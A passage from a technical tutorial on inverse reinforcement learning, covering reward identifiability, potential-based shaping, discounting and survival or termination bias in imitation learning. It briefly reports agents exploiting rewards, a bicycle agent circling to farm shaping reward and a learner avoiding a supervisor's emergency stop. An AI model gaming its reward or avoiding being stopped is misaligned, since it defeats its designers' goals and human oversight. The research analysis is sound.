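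A little exploration can bring excluded rewards back into the smaller set. Lazzati and colleagues show that once the observer knows where an untried action leads, and it differs from where the demonstrator's action leads, the set again contains rewards under which the untried action has the higher immediate reward. The commuter's true reward returns to the set once the observer knows that going back from the stop leads home and that cycling leads to the bridge. The observer doesn't need to know where the road and the towpath go, because even if both led straight to the office, cycling would be worth −4, which is still less than the bus at −3.

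With the older definition, the smaller set is almost useless. The observer doesn't know which action the demonstrator would take in an unvisited state, so a reward that is certain to fit must make all actions optimal there, wherever they lead. If the data miss at least one state at every step, then at each step from the second on, the demonstrator's actions and all actions in unvisited states must have the same reward. Only the actions that the demonstrator rejected in visited states can have a lower reward. A and B don't meet this condition, because they distinguish between staying in the West room and leaving it.

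### Asking the demonstrator

An observer who can question the demonstrator can ask what it would do in the West room, which takes only one question because only one room is unvisited. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati and colleagues prove that for some problems, any algorithm that reliably learns the feasible set must ask for the demonstrator's action at least as many times as there are states. The negative result for large problems mentioned earlier follows from this bound.

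Their example can be retold with tea and coffee. Each morning the demonstrator wakes up in one of S towns and chooses one of the two drinks, and then the task ends. The reward for tea is the same unknown number θ, between −1 and 1, in every town, and the reward for coffee is 0. If the demonstrator drinks tea everywhere, any θ from 0 to 1 fits. If it drinks coffee in just one town, only θ = 0 fits, because tea elsewhere requires θ to be at least 0 and coffee in that town requires it to be at most 0. An observer who has asked about every town but one, and heard "tea" each time, still does not know whether the feasible set is the interval from 0 to 1 or the single point 0.

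All the towns in this example are in the support, since the demonstrator can wake up in any of them. The difficulty comes from the definition of the set, under which one exception has the same effect as a million. In practice, one exception would hardly matter. If all towns are equally likely and the observer wrongly settles on θ = 1, the demonstrator who drinks coffee in one town falls short of the best possible return by only 1/S. Lazzati and colleagues prefer this shortfall as a measure, but it does not help with the West room. It counts only what happens from the start, so it is zero for both A and B.

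### Several imperfect demonstrators

Another demonstrator may have gone where the first did not, perhaps by mistake. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, combine recordings from several demonstrators who share a goal but pursue it imperfectly. For each demonstrator k, the observer specifies an upper limit εₖ on how far the demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible. A reward is feasible if every demonstrator's shortfall under it is within the limit, so the feasible set is the intersection of one set per demonstrator. To give the limits a definite scale, rewards must be non-negative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs, and returns are multiplied by 1 − γ.

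On this scale, reward A gives 1/3 each for going east from the Hall, staying in the East room and leaving the West room. Reward B gives the last 1/3 for staying in the West room instead of leaving it. Suppose a second demonstrator mistakenly enters the West room on its first move, comes straight back and then follows the usual route. The best possible return is 0.333 under both rewards. The second demonstrator earns 0.300 under A, which is 0.033 below the best, and 0.270 under B, which is 0.063 below.

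If the observer declares a limit of 0.05, A stays in the set and B drops out, so the second demonstrator's mistake determines how an agent should behave in the West room. But a limit of 0.1 would keep both rewards, and a limit of 0.02 would exclude both, including the true one. Kim and colleagues assume in their guarantees that the limit never excludes a reward they want to recover.

They also show that a new demonstrator is certain to shrink the set if its limit is below α/n, where n is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and α is the share of the new demonstrator's discounted time spent on other pairs. The reason is that the set already includes the reward that gives 1/n to each of those n pairs, since the earlier demonstrators earn the maximum under it. The new demonstrator falls short of that maximum by α/n. In the building, n is 2 and α is 0.19, so any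 limit below 0.095 rules out at least this reward.

The method does not need any demonstrator to be nearly optimal, provided that together they cover enough. Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcut portals. In one version, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the next knew two, and so on. In the other, each knew a single portal and ignored the rest. They measured error as the gap, under the learned reward, between the best possible return and the return of the truly optimal policy. They compared their method with a maximum-entropy method, which fits one reward to all the demonstrations, assuming that better actions are more frequent.

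| What demonstrators know | Number of demonstrators | Kim and colleagues | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more portal each time | 1 | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| One more portal each time | 20 | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| A single portal each | 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| A single portal each | 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

The last two rows are more impressive, because all 20 demonstrators were poor and the maximum-entropy method learned almost nothing from the additional ones. But each run started from a random square, so every demonstrator had some chance of visiting every square. The additional demonstrators contributed actions that the others had not tried. The experiment did not test the harder case of squares that no demonstrator had visited.

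A second experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on arithmetic problems that require calls to five tools, including one for addition and one for division. Each of five demonstrators used one tool correctly and made incorrect calls to the others. Kim and colleagues checked how often the learned model ranked a correct answer above an answer with at most one wrong call. The rate rose from 64 per cent with one demonstrator to 75 per cent with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32 per cent, worse than the 50 per cent for a constant reward, presumably because most of the calls it learned from were wrong.

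In practice, we may not know how imperfect each demonstrator is. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning the limits, starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance. For pairs that no demonstrator visited, they offer an optional penalty that makes such pairs look worse than the alternatives. The penalty is a choice of default behaviour, which the recordings neither support nor contradict.

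Tran and colleagues use other people's recordings even when each person wants something different. They assume that the demonstrators are soft-optimal and that their preferences between actions are mixtures of a few shared patterns. Suppose two patterns, dislike of crowds and dislike of delay, explain most commuters' choices. The observer can estimate how much of each our commuter has from her choices at home and at the stop, and can learn from other commuters how each pattern affects choices at the bridge. The observer can then predict her choices at the bridge, although she has never been there. This works only if the commuters who visit the bridge differ enough for the observer to separate the patterns.

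In experiments in three domains, the method recovered rewards outside each demonstrator's support better than the alternatives Tran and colleagues tested. With 128 demonstrators, it was also up to 13 times faster than a comparable method that treats each demonstrator separately. An observer can check the assumption of shared patterns against people's actual choices. But if our commuter has a private reason to prefer the towpath, her choices at home and at the stop may never show it, and the prediction for the bridge will be wrong.

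## Potential shaping: changes to the reward that no behaviour reveals

If the observer asks the demonstrator what it would do in the West room, the answer rules out either reward A or reward B. But any answer that fits A also fits reward C, because A and C differ only by potential shaping, which leaves every action's advantage gap the same. The observer therefore cannot distinguish A from C by watching the demonstrator or asking about its actions in this building.

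### Extra rewards for learners

Potential shaping comes from ordinary reinforcement learning. An agent that is rewarded only at a distant goal may wander for a long time before it receives any reward. To help agents learn faster, engineers add smaller rewards for progress along the way, a practice known as *shaping*.

Extra reward can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. In a 1998 experiment described in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal and gave it extra reward for progress. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the extra reward repeatedly without reaching the goal.

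The same thing happens in the three-room building if we take reward A and add 9 for walking from the Hall into the West room. The agent now gains 8 each time it goes west, then walks back for a reward of 0 and repeats. This loop is worth about 42 in total, while the demonstrator's route is worth 0.

Reward C contains the same bonus of 9, but an agent that optimises C doesn't circle, because C also subtracts 10 when the agent leaves the West room. A loss of 10 one step later is equivalent to a loss of 9 now, so it exactly cancels the bonus.

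### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that shaping with this kind of cancellation never changes the set of optimal policies. The shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where Φ can be any function of the state, and the result holds for any transition rule.

To see why, follow an agent through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the discounted extra rewards:

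[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. So does γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. After n steps, the sum is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows, leaving −Φ(s₀). (In tasks that end, Φ must be zero at the end; a later section discusses problems with this condition.) The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount and cannot change which one is best.

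For the step from A to C, Φ is 10 in the West room and 0 elsewhere:

| Path | Extra rewards | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Hall, then stay in the East room | 0, 0, 0, … | 0 |
| Hall, West room, Hall, then stay in the East room | 9, −10, 0, … | 9 − 9 = 0 |
| Hall, then stay in the West room | 9, −1, −1, … | 9 − 9 = 0 |
| West room, Hall, then stay in the East room | −10, 0, 0, … | −10 |
| Stay in the West room | −1, −1, −1, … | −10 |

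Compared with A, C leaves the return of every path from the Hall unchanged and lowers the return of every path from the West room by 10. An agent in the West room therefore loses the same amount whatever it does next.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for any policy, good or bad, shaping lowers the value of each state s by Φ(s) and lowers the Q-value of every action in s by the same amount. The differences between the Q-values of actions in a state therefore stay the same, and so does the ranking of all policies from best to worst.

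It is tempting to summarise the theorem by saying that an agent earns no shaping reward by going round in a circle. Bahrpeyma points out that this isn't quite right. If Φ is −10 in every room, shaping adds 1 to the reward for every step, so each lap does earn something. But the agent would have earned the same by standing still, so it has no reason to circle. (This also makes adding a constant to every reward a special case of shaping.)

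The potential can change over time. Bahrpeyma cites a 2012 theorem by Devlin and Kudenko showing that the terms still cancel if each move subtracts the old state's potential at the time the agent leaves it and adds the new state's potential at the time the agent arrives.

### Whether any other change is safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, restates. If an added reward F(s, a, s′) does not have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), then there is at least one combination of transition rule and original reward for which no policy that is optimal with F is optimal without it. So when the states, actions and γ are known but the transition rule is not, shaping is the only additive change guaranteed to preserve optimal policies.

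The guarantee covers all environments and all original rewards. In one particular environment with one particular reward, many changes other than shaping are also harmless. As we saw, raising the penalty for going west in reward A from 1 to 10 is one of them. But if the original reward had made going west better than going east by 5, the same extra penalty of 9 would have reversed the agent's choice.

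The converse is easy to prove for a building in which every move is certain. Suppose adding F never changes the optimal policies, whatever the original reward. Then we can safely add F to the zero reward, under which every policy is optimal. Every policy must still be optimal afterwards, so all paths from the same room must collect the same total of F. Call this total −Φ(s). A path that begins with a move from s to s′ collects F(s, a, s′) at once and −Φ(s′) from the next step onwards, so

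−Φ(s) = F(s, a, s′) − γΦ(s′).

Rearranging gives F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is potential shaping.

This proof works even if the engineer knows where every door leads, so the converse doesn't require complete ignorance of the dynamics. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) extend it to partial knowledge. For instance, an engineer may know that a robot moves on a grid and cannot jump between distant squares, but not where the walls are. They prove that shaping remains the only additive change that is safe in every environment the engineer considers possible, provided that whenever an agent could move from one state to either of two others, one action might take it to the first and a different action might take it to the second.

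The west door that sticks one time in ten violates this condition, because no action other than trying the door leads to either outcome. Suppose we add 1 to the reward when the door opens and subtract 9 when it sticks. The average change is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, and the agent can't choose whether the door sticks, so its best policy stays the same even though no potential Φ produces this change.

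### How a help to learners became a problem for observers

Shaping cannot affect which policy is best, but it can affect how quickly an agent finds it. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains how this works in Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated Q-values and corrects one entry after each move. The paper compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that doesn't, but whose table starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. If both have the same experiences, they make the same corrections, so their tables always differ by Φ(s). Because this difference is the same for all actions in a state, learners that choose by comparing the Q-values of actions will behave identically.

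In other words, the potential acts as a first guess at the values, and the quality of that guess can affect how long a learner takes to reach the goal. Wiewiora cites earlier work on tasks with a distant goal. If the learner's initial estimates are too low, the time it needs to get there even once may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. With optimistic estimates in a deterministic environment, the time grows only polynomially.

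The perfect guess is the true value function. If we set Φ = V, the shaped reward of each action becomes r(s, a) plus the discounted expected value of the next state, minus V(s). This is the action's advantage gap with a minus sign. For the commuter, it gives:

| State | Action | True reward | Shaped with Φ = V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Walk to the stop | −1 | 0 |
| Home | Cycle | −2 | −1 |
| Stop | Wait | −2 | 0 |
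| Stop | Go back | −1 | −0.9 |
| Bridge | Road | −2.5 | 0 |
| Bridge | Towpath | −3.5 | −1 |

This reward is close to ideal for a learner. The best action in each state is the one with the highest immediate reward, so the learner doesn't need to plan ahead.

The last column fits the commuter's behaviour as well as her true reward does, but an observer who wants to understand her can't learn from it that she dislikes waiting for the bus twice as much as walking to the stop. It shows only what she does and how much she would lose by doing something else. Ng and colleagues were looking for changes to the reward that speed up learning without affecting what the agent eventually does, but an observer who sees only that eventual behaviour cannot detect such changes.

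Watching the commuter while she is still learning her way around would not identify her reward either. Wiewiora's result implies that a shaped reward or different initial expectations could explain the same early mistakes.

### Which changes each demonstrator hides

Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function f that takes a reward R and returns the data an observer would have after unlimited recording, such as the demonstrator's policy. The *invariances* of the data source are the changes to the reward that leave the data the same. Formally, a set T of transformations describes the invariances of f if f(R₁) = f(R₂) exactly when some transformation in T turns R₁ into R₂.

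*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses the same framework. Besides shaping and the positive scaling of all rewards, both papers consider *next-state redistribution*, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action but keeps the action's expected reward the same. The change to the sticky door was a redistribution. Redistribution also allows any reward for impossible moves, such as walking through a wall from the East room to the West room. It requires a reward that depends on the next state, so it cannot change a table that lists one number per state and action.

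The largest class they consider contains every change that preserves the set of optimal policies in a given environment. A reward R₂ belongs to it if there is a function Ψ of the state such that

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s) for every state s and action a,

with equality exactly when a is one of the best actions under the original reward. Here E is the average over next states, and Ψ turns out to be the value function of R₂. This is the recipe we used to write down the rewards for the building, except that every inferior action must now have a strictly positive gap. The class therefore includes shaping, scaling and redistribution, as well as changes to the size of a gap.

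An observer can detect more of these changes with some demonstrators than with others. A *Boltzmann-rational* demonstrator follows a softmax rule, choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). A larger β makes it pick the best action more reliably. It resembles a soft-optimal demonstrator, but it evaluates each action as if it would make no mistakes afterwards.

The table gives the results for unlimited recordings, assuming that the observer knows the environment, γ, and the demonstrator's λ or β.

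| Change to the reward | Optimal | Soft-optimal | Boltzmann-rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | Undetectable | Undetectable | Undetectable |
| Next-state redistribution | Undetectable | Undetectable | Undetectable |
| Positive scaling | Undetectable | Detectable | Detectable |
| Different size of gap for an inferior action | Undetectable | Detectable | Detectable |
| Different best action in a state the optimal demonstrator never visits | Undetectable | Detectable | Detectable |

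We can check this in the building for the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. The logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities is β times the difference between their Q-values. The observer can therefore calculate both gaps and d. Only the three values remain unknown, and these are the shaping freedom. With β = 1, the demonstrator chooses to stay in the West room 27 per cent of the time under A and C, and 73 per cent under B. Soft-optimal demonstrators have the same invariances, and a later section derives the formula for their rewards.

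The last row assumes that the state is reachable. Demonstrators who take every action with nonzero probability eventually visit every reachable state, so their demonstrations leave behaviour unspecified only in unreachable states.

Skalse and colleagues assume that an optimal demonstrator takes every best action at least some of the time, so any action it never takes must be strictly worse. If there is such an action, the reward cannot be zero everywhere, because a demonstrator with that reward would take every action. If an optimal demonstrator instead always breaks ties the same way, its behaviour is compatible with even more rewards.

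Demonstrators who make mistakes are more informative than one who makes none because they make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, so the frequencies show how much worse each action is than the best one. Suppose instead that an otherwise optimal demonstrator picked an action at random one time in ten, regardless of the consequences. It would occasionally end up in the West room and show the observer which action is best there, but the observer would learn nothing about how much worse the other actions are.

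### When an ambiguity is harmless

An observer doesn't always need to know the exact reward. Skalse and colleagues offer a test for whether the remaining ambiguity matters. Treat the intended use as another function g, which takes a reward and returns whatever the observer wants to compute from it, for example an optimal policy. The ambiguity is harmless if any two rewards that produce the same data also give the same result:

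f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

The intended use of a learned reward must give the same answer under every change to the reward that leaves the data unchanged. If it doesn't, a better algorithm will not help, because two rewards that produce the same data can require different answers.

Applied to recordings of the optimal demonstrator in the building, the test gives different answers for the two freedoms:

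| Intended use | Shaping freedom | Unspecified-policy freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Find the best route from the Hall | Harmless | Harmless |
| Find the best action in every room | Harmless | Harmful |
| Find out what the demonstrator likes | Harmful | Harmful |

The first two rows follow from how agents act under A, B and C. In the third row, either freedom can misrepresent the demonstrator's motives. These answers hold for the building as it is. Whether shaping remains harmless after the doors move is covered in a later section.

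The test can also help an observer choose what data to collect. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons between short fragments of behaviour can remove the shaping freedom completely. In the commuter example, the bonus of 5 at the stop makes walking there worth 3 instead of −1. Comparing whole trips from home cannot reveal the bonus, because it cancels on every trip. But we could ask her whether she would rather walk to the stop or do nothing. She would prefer to do nothing under her true reward and to walk under the shaped one.

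This question is hard to answer properly, because she has to judge the walk on its own and ignore that it brings her closer to the bus. The result also assumes that people make errors of one particular form, which become rarer as the difference between the options grows. Skalse and colleagues stress that the result relies heavily on this assumption.

### Demonstrators who discount differently

Shaping cancels only if the agent discounts with the same γ that appears in the shaping formula. We built reward C with γ = 0.9. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 receives it instead. Going west earns 8 at once, and staying there gives −2 per step, which adds up to −4 × 0.5 = −2 after discounting. The agent therefore goes west and stays, for a return of 6. With reward A, the same agent would have gone east, so A and C are interchangeable for the original demonstrator but not for this more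 impatient agent.

People may not have a fixed discount factor. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, cite extensive evidence that *hyperbolic* discounting describes people better than exponential discounting does. It gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt) instead of γᵗ, where k is a positive constant, so preferences can reverse as time passes.

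In their example, someone can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1, then exercise for −16, then enjoy the benefits for 30. At each of the first two steps, the person can go home instead, for 0. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the outset, so buying the membership and exercising looks better than going home. Once the person is inside, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

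Such a person's behaviour depends on whether they expect to change their mind. A *resolute* agent sticks to the original plan and exercises. A *naïve* agent buys the membership but then goes home instead of exercising. A *sophisticated* agent foresees that they would skip the exercise, so they never buy the membership. With exponential discounting, all three would do the same thing, because a plan that is best at the start remains best later.

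Suppose an observer sees the naïve agent buy a membership and go home. We can construct a second reward that explains this equally well:

| Action | Skalse and Abate's reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercise | −16 | −1 |
| Enjoy the benefits | 30 | 0 |
| Go home | 0 | 0 |

Under both rewards, the naïve agent values buying a membership 1 more than going home and, once inside, values exercising 1 less than going home. Even if the agent made occasional mistakes, it would make them equally often under both rewards, so more data would not distinguish the rewards. But one reward describes a person who wants to be fit and keeps putting it off, while the other describes someone who likes having a membership and has no wish to exercise.

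Suppose we want to find the best policy for this person without the reversals, using exponential discounting with γ = 0.9. Under the original reward, exercising is worth −16 + 0.9 × 30 = 11 once the person is inside, so the best policy is to buy the membership and exercise. Under the alternative reward, the best policy is to buy the membership and go home. We cannot tell from the recordings which policy is right, even though they cover everything the person does.

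Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is very general for versions of all three agents that choose by a softmax, in tasks that always end within a fixed number of steps. In almost any such task, every reward has an alternative that produces exactly the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting with factor γ. This holds unless γ equals the weight that the demonstrator gives to a reward one step away, which is 1/2 in the gym. Even then, the problem returns in some environments unless the demonstrator discounts exponentially over the whole length of the task.

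For naïve and sophisticated demonstrators, they also show that the undetectable changes are a generalised form of potential shaping. These changes still lower all Q-values in a state by the same amount, but the new reward has no simple formula, and an observer has to calculate it backwards from the end of the task. The two gym rewards are related in this way, with a potential of 30 in the state where the person enjoys the benefits and 0 elsewhere. If we only want to predict what the same person will do at the same gym, we can use either one.

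## Imitation agents that avoid or rush the end of an episode

Adding the same number to every reward doesn't change behaviour in the three-room building, because the walk never ends. The commuter's trip ends at the office, so the same change can stop her from going to work. Suppose we add 1 to every reward in her table but leave the office at zero. Walking to the stop and going back home now each have reward 0, so she can walk back and forth forever for a total of 0, whereas taking the bus from home gives a total of −1. If the office also gives a reward of 1 per step forever, she takes the bus as before.

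### A constant reward in a task that ends

In this example, γ = 0.9 and the task takes five steps to finish. The agent can also wander forever, or end the episode on the first step by failing, such as by crashing. The table shows how much a constant reward adds to the discounted return in each case.

| What the agent does | +1 per step until the end | −1 per step until the end | +1 per step, also after the end |
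|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes on the fifth step | 4.1 | −4.1 | 10 |
| Wanders forever | 10 | −10 | 10 |
| Fails on the first step | 1 | −1 | 10 |

With +1 per step, wandering collects 5.9 more than finishing, so the agent never finishes unless the reward for success is more than 9. The threshold is higher than 5.9 because the success reward arrives on the fifth step and is discounted. This preference for staying in the episode is called *survival bias*. With −1 per step, the agent ends the episode as quickly as it can, even by failing, unless the reward for success is more than about 4.7. This is called *termination bias*. In the last column, the constant adds 10 whatever the agent does, so it has no effect on the agent's behaviour.

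The last column is potential shaping with Φ = −10 in every state, including the terminal one. For tasks that end, the usual version of the theorem instead sets Φ to zero in the terminal state. Shaping then adds 0.9 × 0 + 10 = 10 to the reward for the final step. Of this, 1 is for the step itself and 9 is for the constant that the agent would have gone on receiving. An engineer who adds 1 to every step leaves out the 9, which is exactly the reward for success needed to make finishing as good as wandering.

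### A classifier's output as the reward

Some imitation algorithms introduced this bias by accident. In generative adversarial imitation learning, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, a classifier learns to distinguish the demonstrator's steps from the agent's. Its output D is the estimated probability that a step came from the demonstrator. The agent receives a higher reward for steps with a higher D, and the two train in turns. Researchers have used several formulas to convert D into a reward:

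| D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

All three formulas rank steps in the same order, but the first is always positive and the second always negative. If the agent copies the demonstrator perfectly, the classifier can do no better than D = 0.5 everywhere, and the reward becomes a constant. Even a perfect imitator can then increase its total reward by prolonging the episode under the first formula, or by cutting it short under the second.

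*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) traced the problem to the assumption that the agent receives no reward after the episode ends. In the paper's example, the demonstrator goes from a start to a halfway point and then to a goal. A second agent goes back from the halfway point to the start once before finishing. A fully trained classifier gives D = 1/2 for the step from the start to the halfway point and D = 2/3 for the step to the goal. The reward for going back is about zero, because the demonstrator never does it. With the positive formula and γ = 0.99, the direct route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44, since the detour collects the reward for the first step twice. The direct route would earn more only if γ were below about 0.73.

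They also showed how well an agent can score through bias alone, without any imitation. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for hopping forward, and its episode ends if it falls. They fixed D at 0.5 for every step, so the agent received the same positive reward whatever it did and learned nothing from the demonstrator. It still reached about a third of the demonstrator's score, more than an agent trained to copy the demonstrator's actions directly. A good score on a task like this is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm has learned what the demonstrator wants.

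The positive formula failed completely on tasks in which a simulated robot arm had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. The agent had 600 demonstrations recorded by people in virtual reality, but the formula gave it no incentive to finish.

Kostrikov and colleagues' solution is to learn a reward for the terminal state. When an episode ends, the agent enters an artificial state that it never leaves, and the classifier scores this state like any other. If the agent never finishes, the artificial state appears only in the demonstrator's recordings, so its reward rises and finishing becomes more attractive. If the agent quits too early, the state appears too often in the agent's recordings and its reward falls. The final step is then worth

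r(s, a) + γ r_end / (1 − γ),

where r_end is the learned reward for the artificial state. With this change, the arm quickly learned from the human demonstrations.

The third formula, used in the related method of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, can produce rewards of either sign, but this doesn't solve the problem by itself. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that early in training, the classifier easily recognises the unskilled agent's steps, so most rewards are negative and the agent learns to end the episode early.

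### Neutral rewards

In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) defended the third formula. They call a reward *neutral* if it can be positive or negative. Their argument assumes an ideal classifier that gives R for the demonstrator's action and either 0 or −R for any other.

Just before the last step, the agent can finish and receive R, or alternate forever between a wrong action and a right one. If wrong actions earn 0, the loop's discounted return is γR/(1 − γ²), which is more than R whenever γ is above 0.618 and reaches 4.7R at γ = 0.9. If wrong actions earn −R, the loop's return is −R/(1 + γ), so the agent finishes.

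They tested the formulas on five small grid tasks, some of which can also end in failure. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Task | What ends the episode | Positive | Negative | Learned terminal reward | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to a goal | Goal | 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fetch a key, unlock a door, reach a goal | Goal | 0 | 100 | 83 | 100 |
| Open the red door out of four | Any door | 0 | 93 | 26 | 97 |
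| Open a red door, then a blue one | Blue door | 0 | 83 | 70 | 91 |
| Reach a goal without touching lava | Goal or lava | 0 | 85 | 76 | 97 |

The 26 per cent for the learned terminal reward is about what an agent would achieve by opening a door at random. Jena and colleagues explain that every ending leads to the same artificial state, so a high reward there makes failure as attractive as success. The comparison is small, with three training runs per method, and it uses their own version of Kostrikov and colleagues' algorithm.

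Wang (2021), *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, compared eight reward formulas on six simulated control tasks. In three of the tasks, including Hopper, the neutral formula scored about 0 on a normalised scale, while the positive formula scored just over 1. In two tasks with fixed-length episodes, all eight formulas scored within 0.04 of each other.

Wang suggests that survival bias may be less widespread than people thought. But in the tasks where the choice of formula mattered, a fall ends the episode, so a bias towards survival helps the agent. These tasks are a poor test of whether the same bias would stop an agent from finishing a job.

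The best evidence comes from *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, for which Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents while varying over 50 design choices. In five of their ten tasks, episodes vary in length and longer ones generally mean better behaviour. On these tasks, the positive reward formula did much better than the others when the algorithm had no artificial terminal state, but the advantage disappeared when they added one. They concluded that much of the learning had come from the bias towards longer episodes rather than from imitating the demonstrator.

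### The same bias in newer methods

Some newer methods learn Q-values directly, without a classifier, and calculate the reward from them with the Bellman equation, which requires a value for the terminal state. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) found in *LS-IQ* that a leading method of this kind set that value to zero, which caused the same biases. They replaced zero with r/(1 − γ), where r is high for endings in the demonstrator's recordings and low for the agent's own. In a toy task, the agent had to reach the middle of a field without entering a zone that ended the episode. It reached the middle reliably with the new value but not with zero.

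The size of the terminal reward can also make training unstable. In *RAPID*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to a drone flying through forests at about 7 metres per second. They first used a terminal reward of 2 for the demonstrator and −2 for the agent. Training became unstable because the drone received high rewards for reaching terminal states even when it was dangerously close to an obstacle. They lowered the 2 to 0 and also changed how the algorithm calculates terminal values. In the densest simulated forest, the drone then flew 40 metres on average, compared with 19 metres for LS-IQ. They made both changes together, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the lower reward.

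In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) dealt with survival bias while improving pi-0.5, a large pretrained robot-control model. Their learned reward is positive for actions that resemble the demonstrator's, so a robot could collect more reward by never completing its task. They subtract the highest reward in the demonstrations and cap the result so that every reward is negative. Negative rewards are fairly safe in their simulated tasks because only success leads to a terminal state. On a threading task, the full method raised the success rate from 14 to 92 per cent, though the experiments do not isolate the effect of the subtraction.

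Even a zero reward can produce the bias if the software handles the end of an episode incorrectly. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) considers an agent whose human supervisor can press an emergency stop. If the software records the stop as a *termination*, the learner treats everything afterwards as worth zero. In one experiment the stops carried no penalty, yet the agent learned to avoid them above all else and its success rate collapsed. Recording the stop as a *truncation* solves the problem, because the learner then counts the estimated value of the next state even though the episode has ended.

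Language models face a similar choice at every step, since they can end an answer by producing an end marker. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) use the log-probability that a trained model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) as a reward. Log-probabilities are never positive, so each additional token tends to lower the total, which favours short answers. Li, Vu and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the log-probability that a half-trained version of the same model assigns, so the reward can be positive or negative. Without the subtraction, the resulting model's win rate against the original was 10 to 20 percentage points lower across four models and three benchmarks.

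### When a constant counts as shaping

The commuter's trips limit how large a constant can be if she stops receiving it at the office. Suppose we add c to every reward except at the office. After discounting, the bus trip lasts 2 steps on average, cycling and taking the road lasts 1.8, and walking back and forth forever lasts 5. The plans are then worth the following from home:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
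| Bus | −3 + 2c |
| Bicycle and road | −4 + 1.8c |
| Walking back and forth forever | −5 + 5c |

Since she takes the bus, c must be between −5 and 2/3. If c were higher, she would never go to work, and if it were lower, she would cycle because that gets her there sooner.

Within this range, the constant doesn't change the best action in any state, but it isn't shaping because it changes the advantage gaps. For example, the gap for cycling from home becomes 1 + 0.2c. If the agent also received c at the office, the gaps would stay the same and the change would be shaping. To classify a reward change, we therefore need to know when episodes end and what the agent receives afterwards.

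The difference matters when the company withdraws the bus. A reward with c = 0.5 fits all of the commuter's recorded trips. But under that reward, cycling to work is worth −3.1 and walking back and forth between home and the stop is worth −2.5, so an agent that plans with it never goes to work.

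## A demonstrator who randomises over actions

An optimal demonstrator in the three-room building never enters the West room, so the observer learns nothing about d, the number that determines what an agent does there. A soft-optimal demonstrator, which receives a bonus of λ times the entropy of its choices, sometimes goes west, and the observer can then infer d from how often it takes each action there.

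### From probabilities to rewards

For a soft-optimal demonstrator, V(s) is the best total of reward and entropy bonus it can expect from state s. Q(s, a) is the total if it takes action a first, leaving out the bonus for the current choice:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)],

where E is the average over next states. In each state, the demonstrator chooses the probabilities π(a | s) that maximise

Σ π(a | s) [Q(s, a) − λ log π(a | s)].

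At the maximum, it cannot gain by moving a little probability from one action to another. This means that the expression in square brackets has the same value for every action. The sum is then an average of identical numbers, so this value is V(s), and λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Substituting for Q and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

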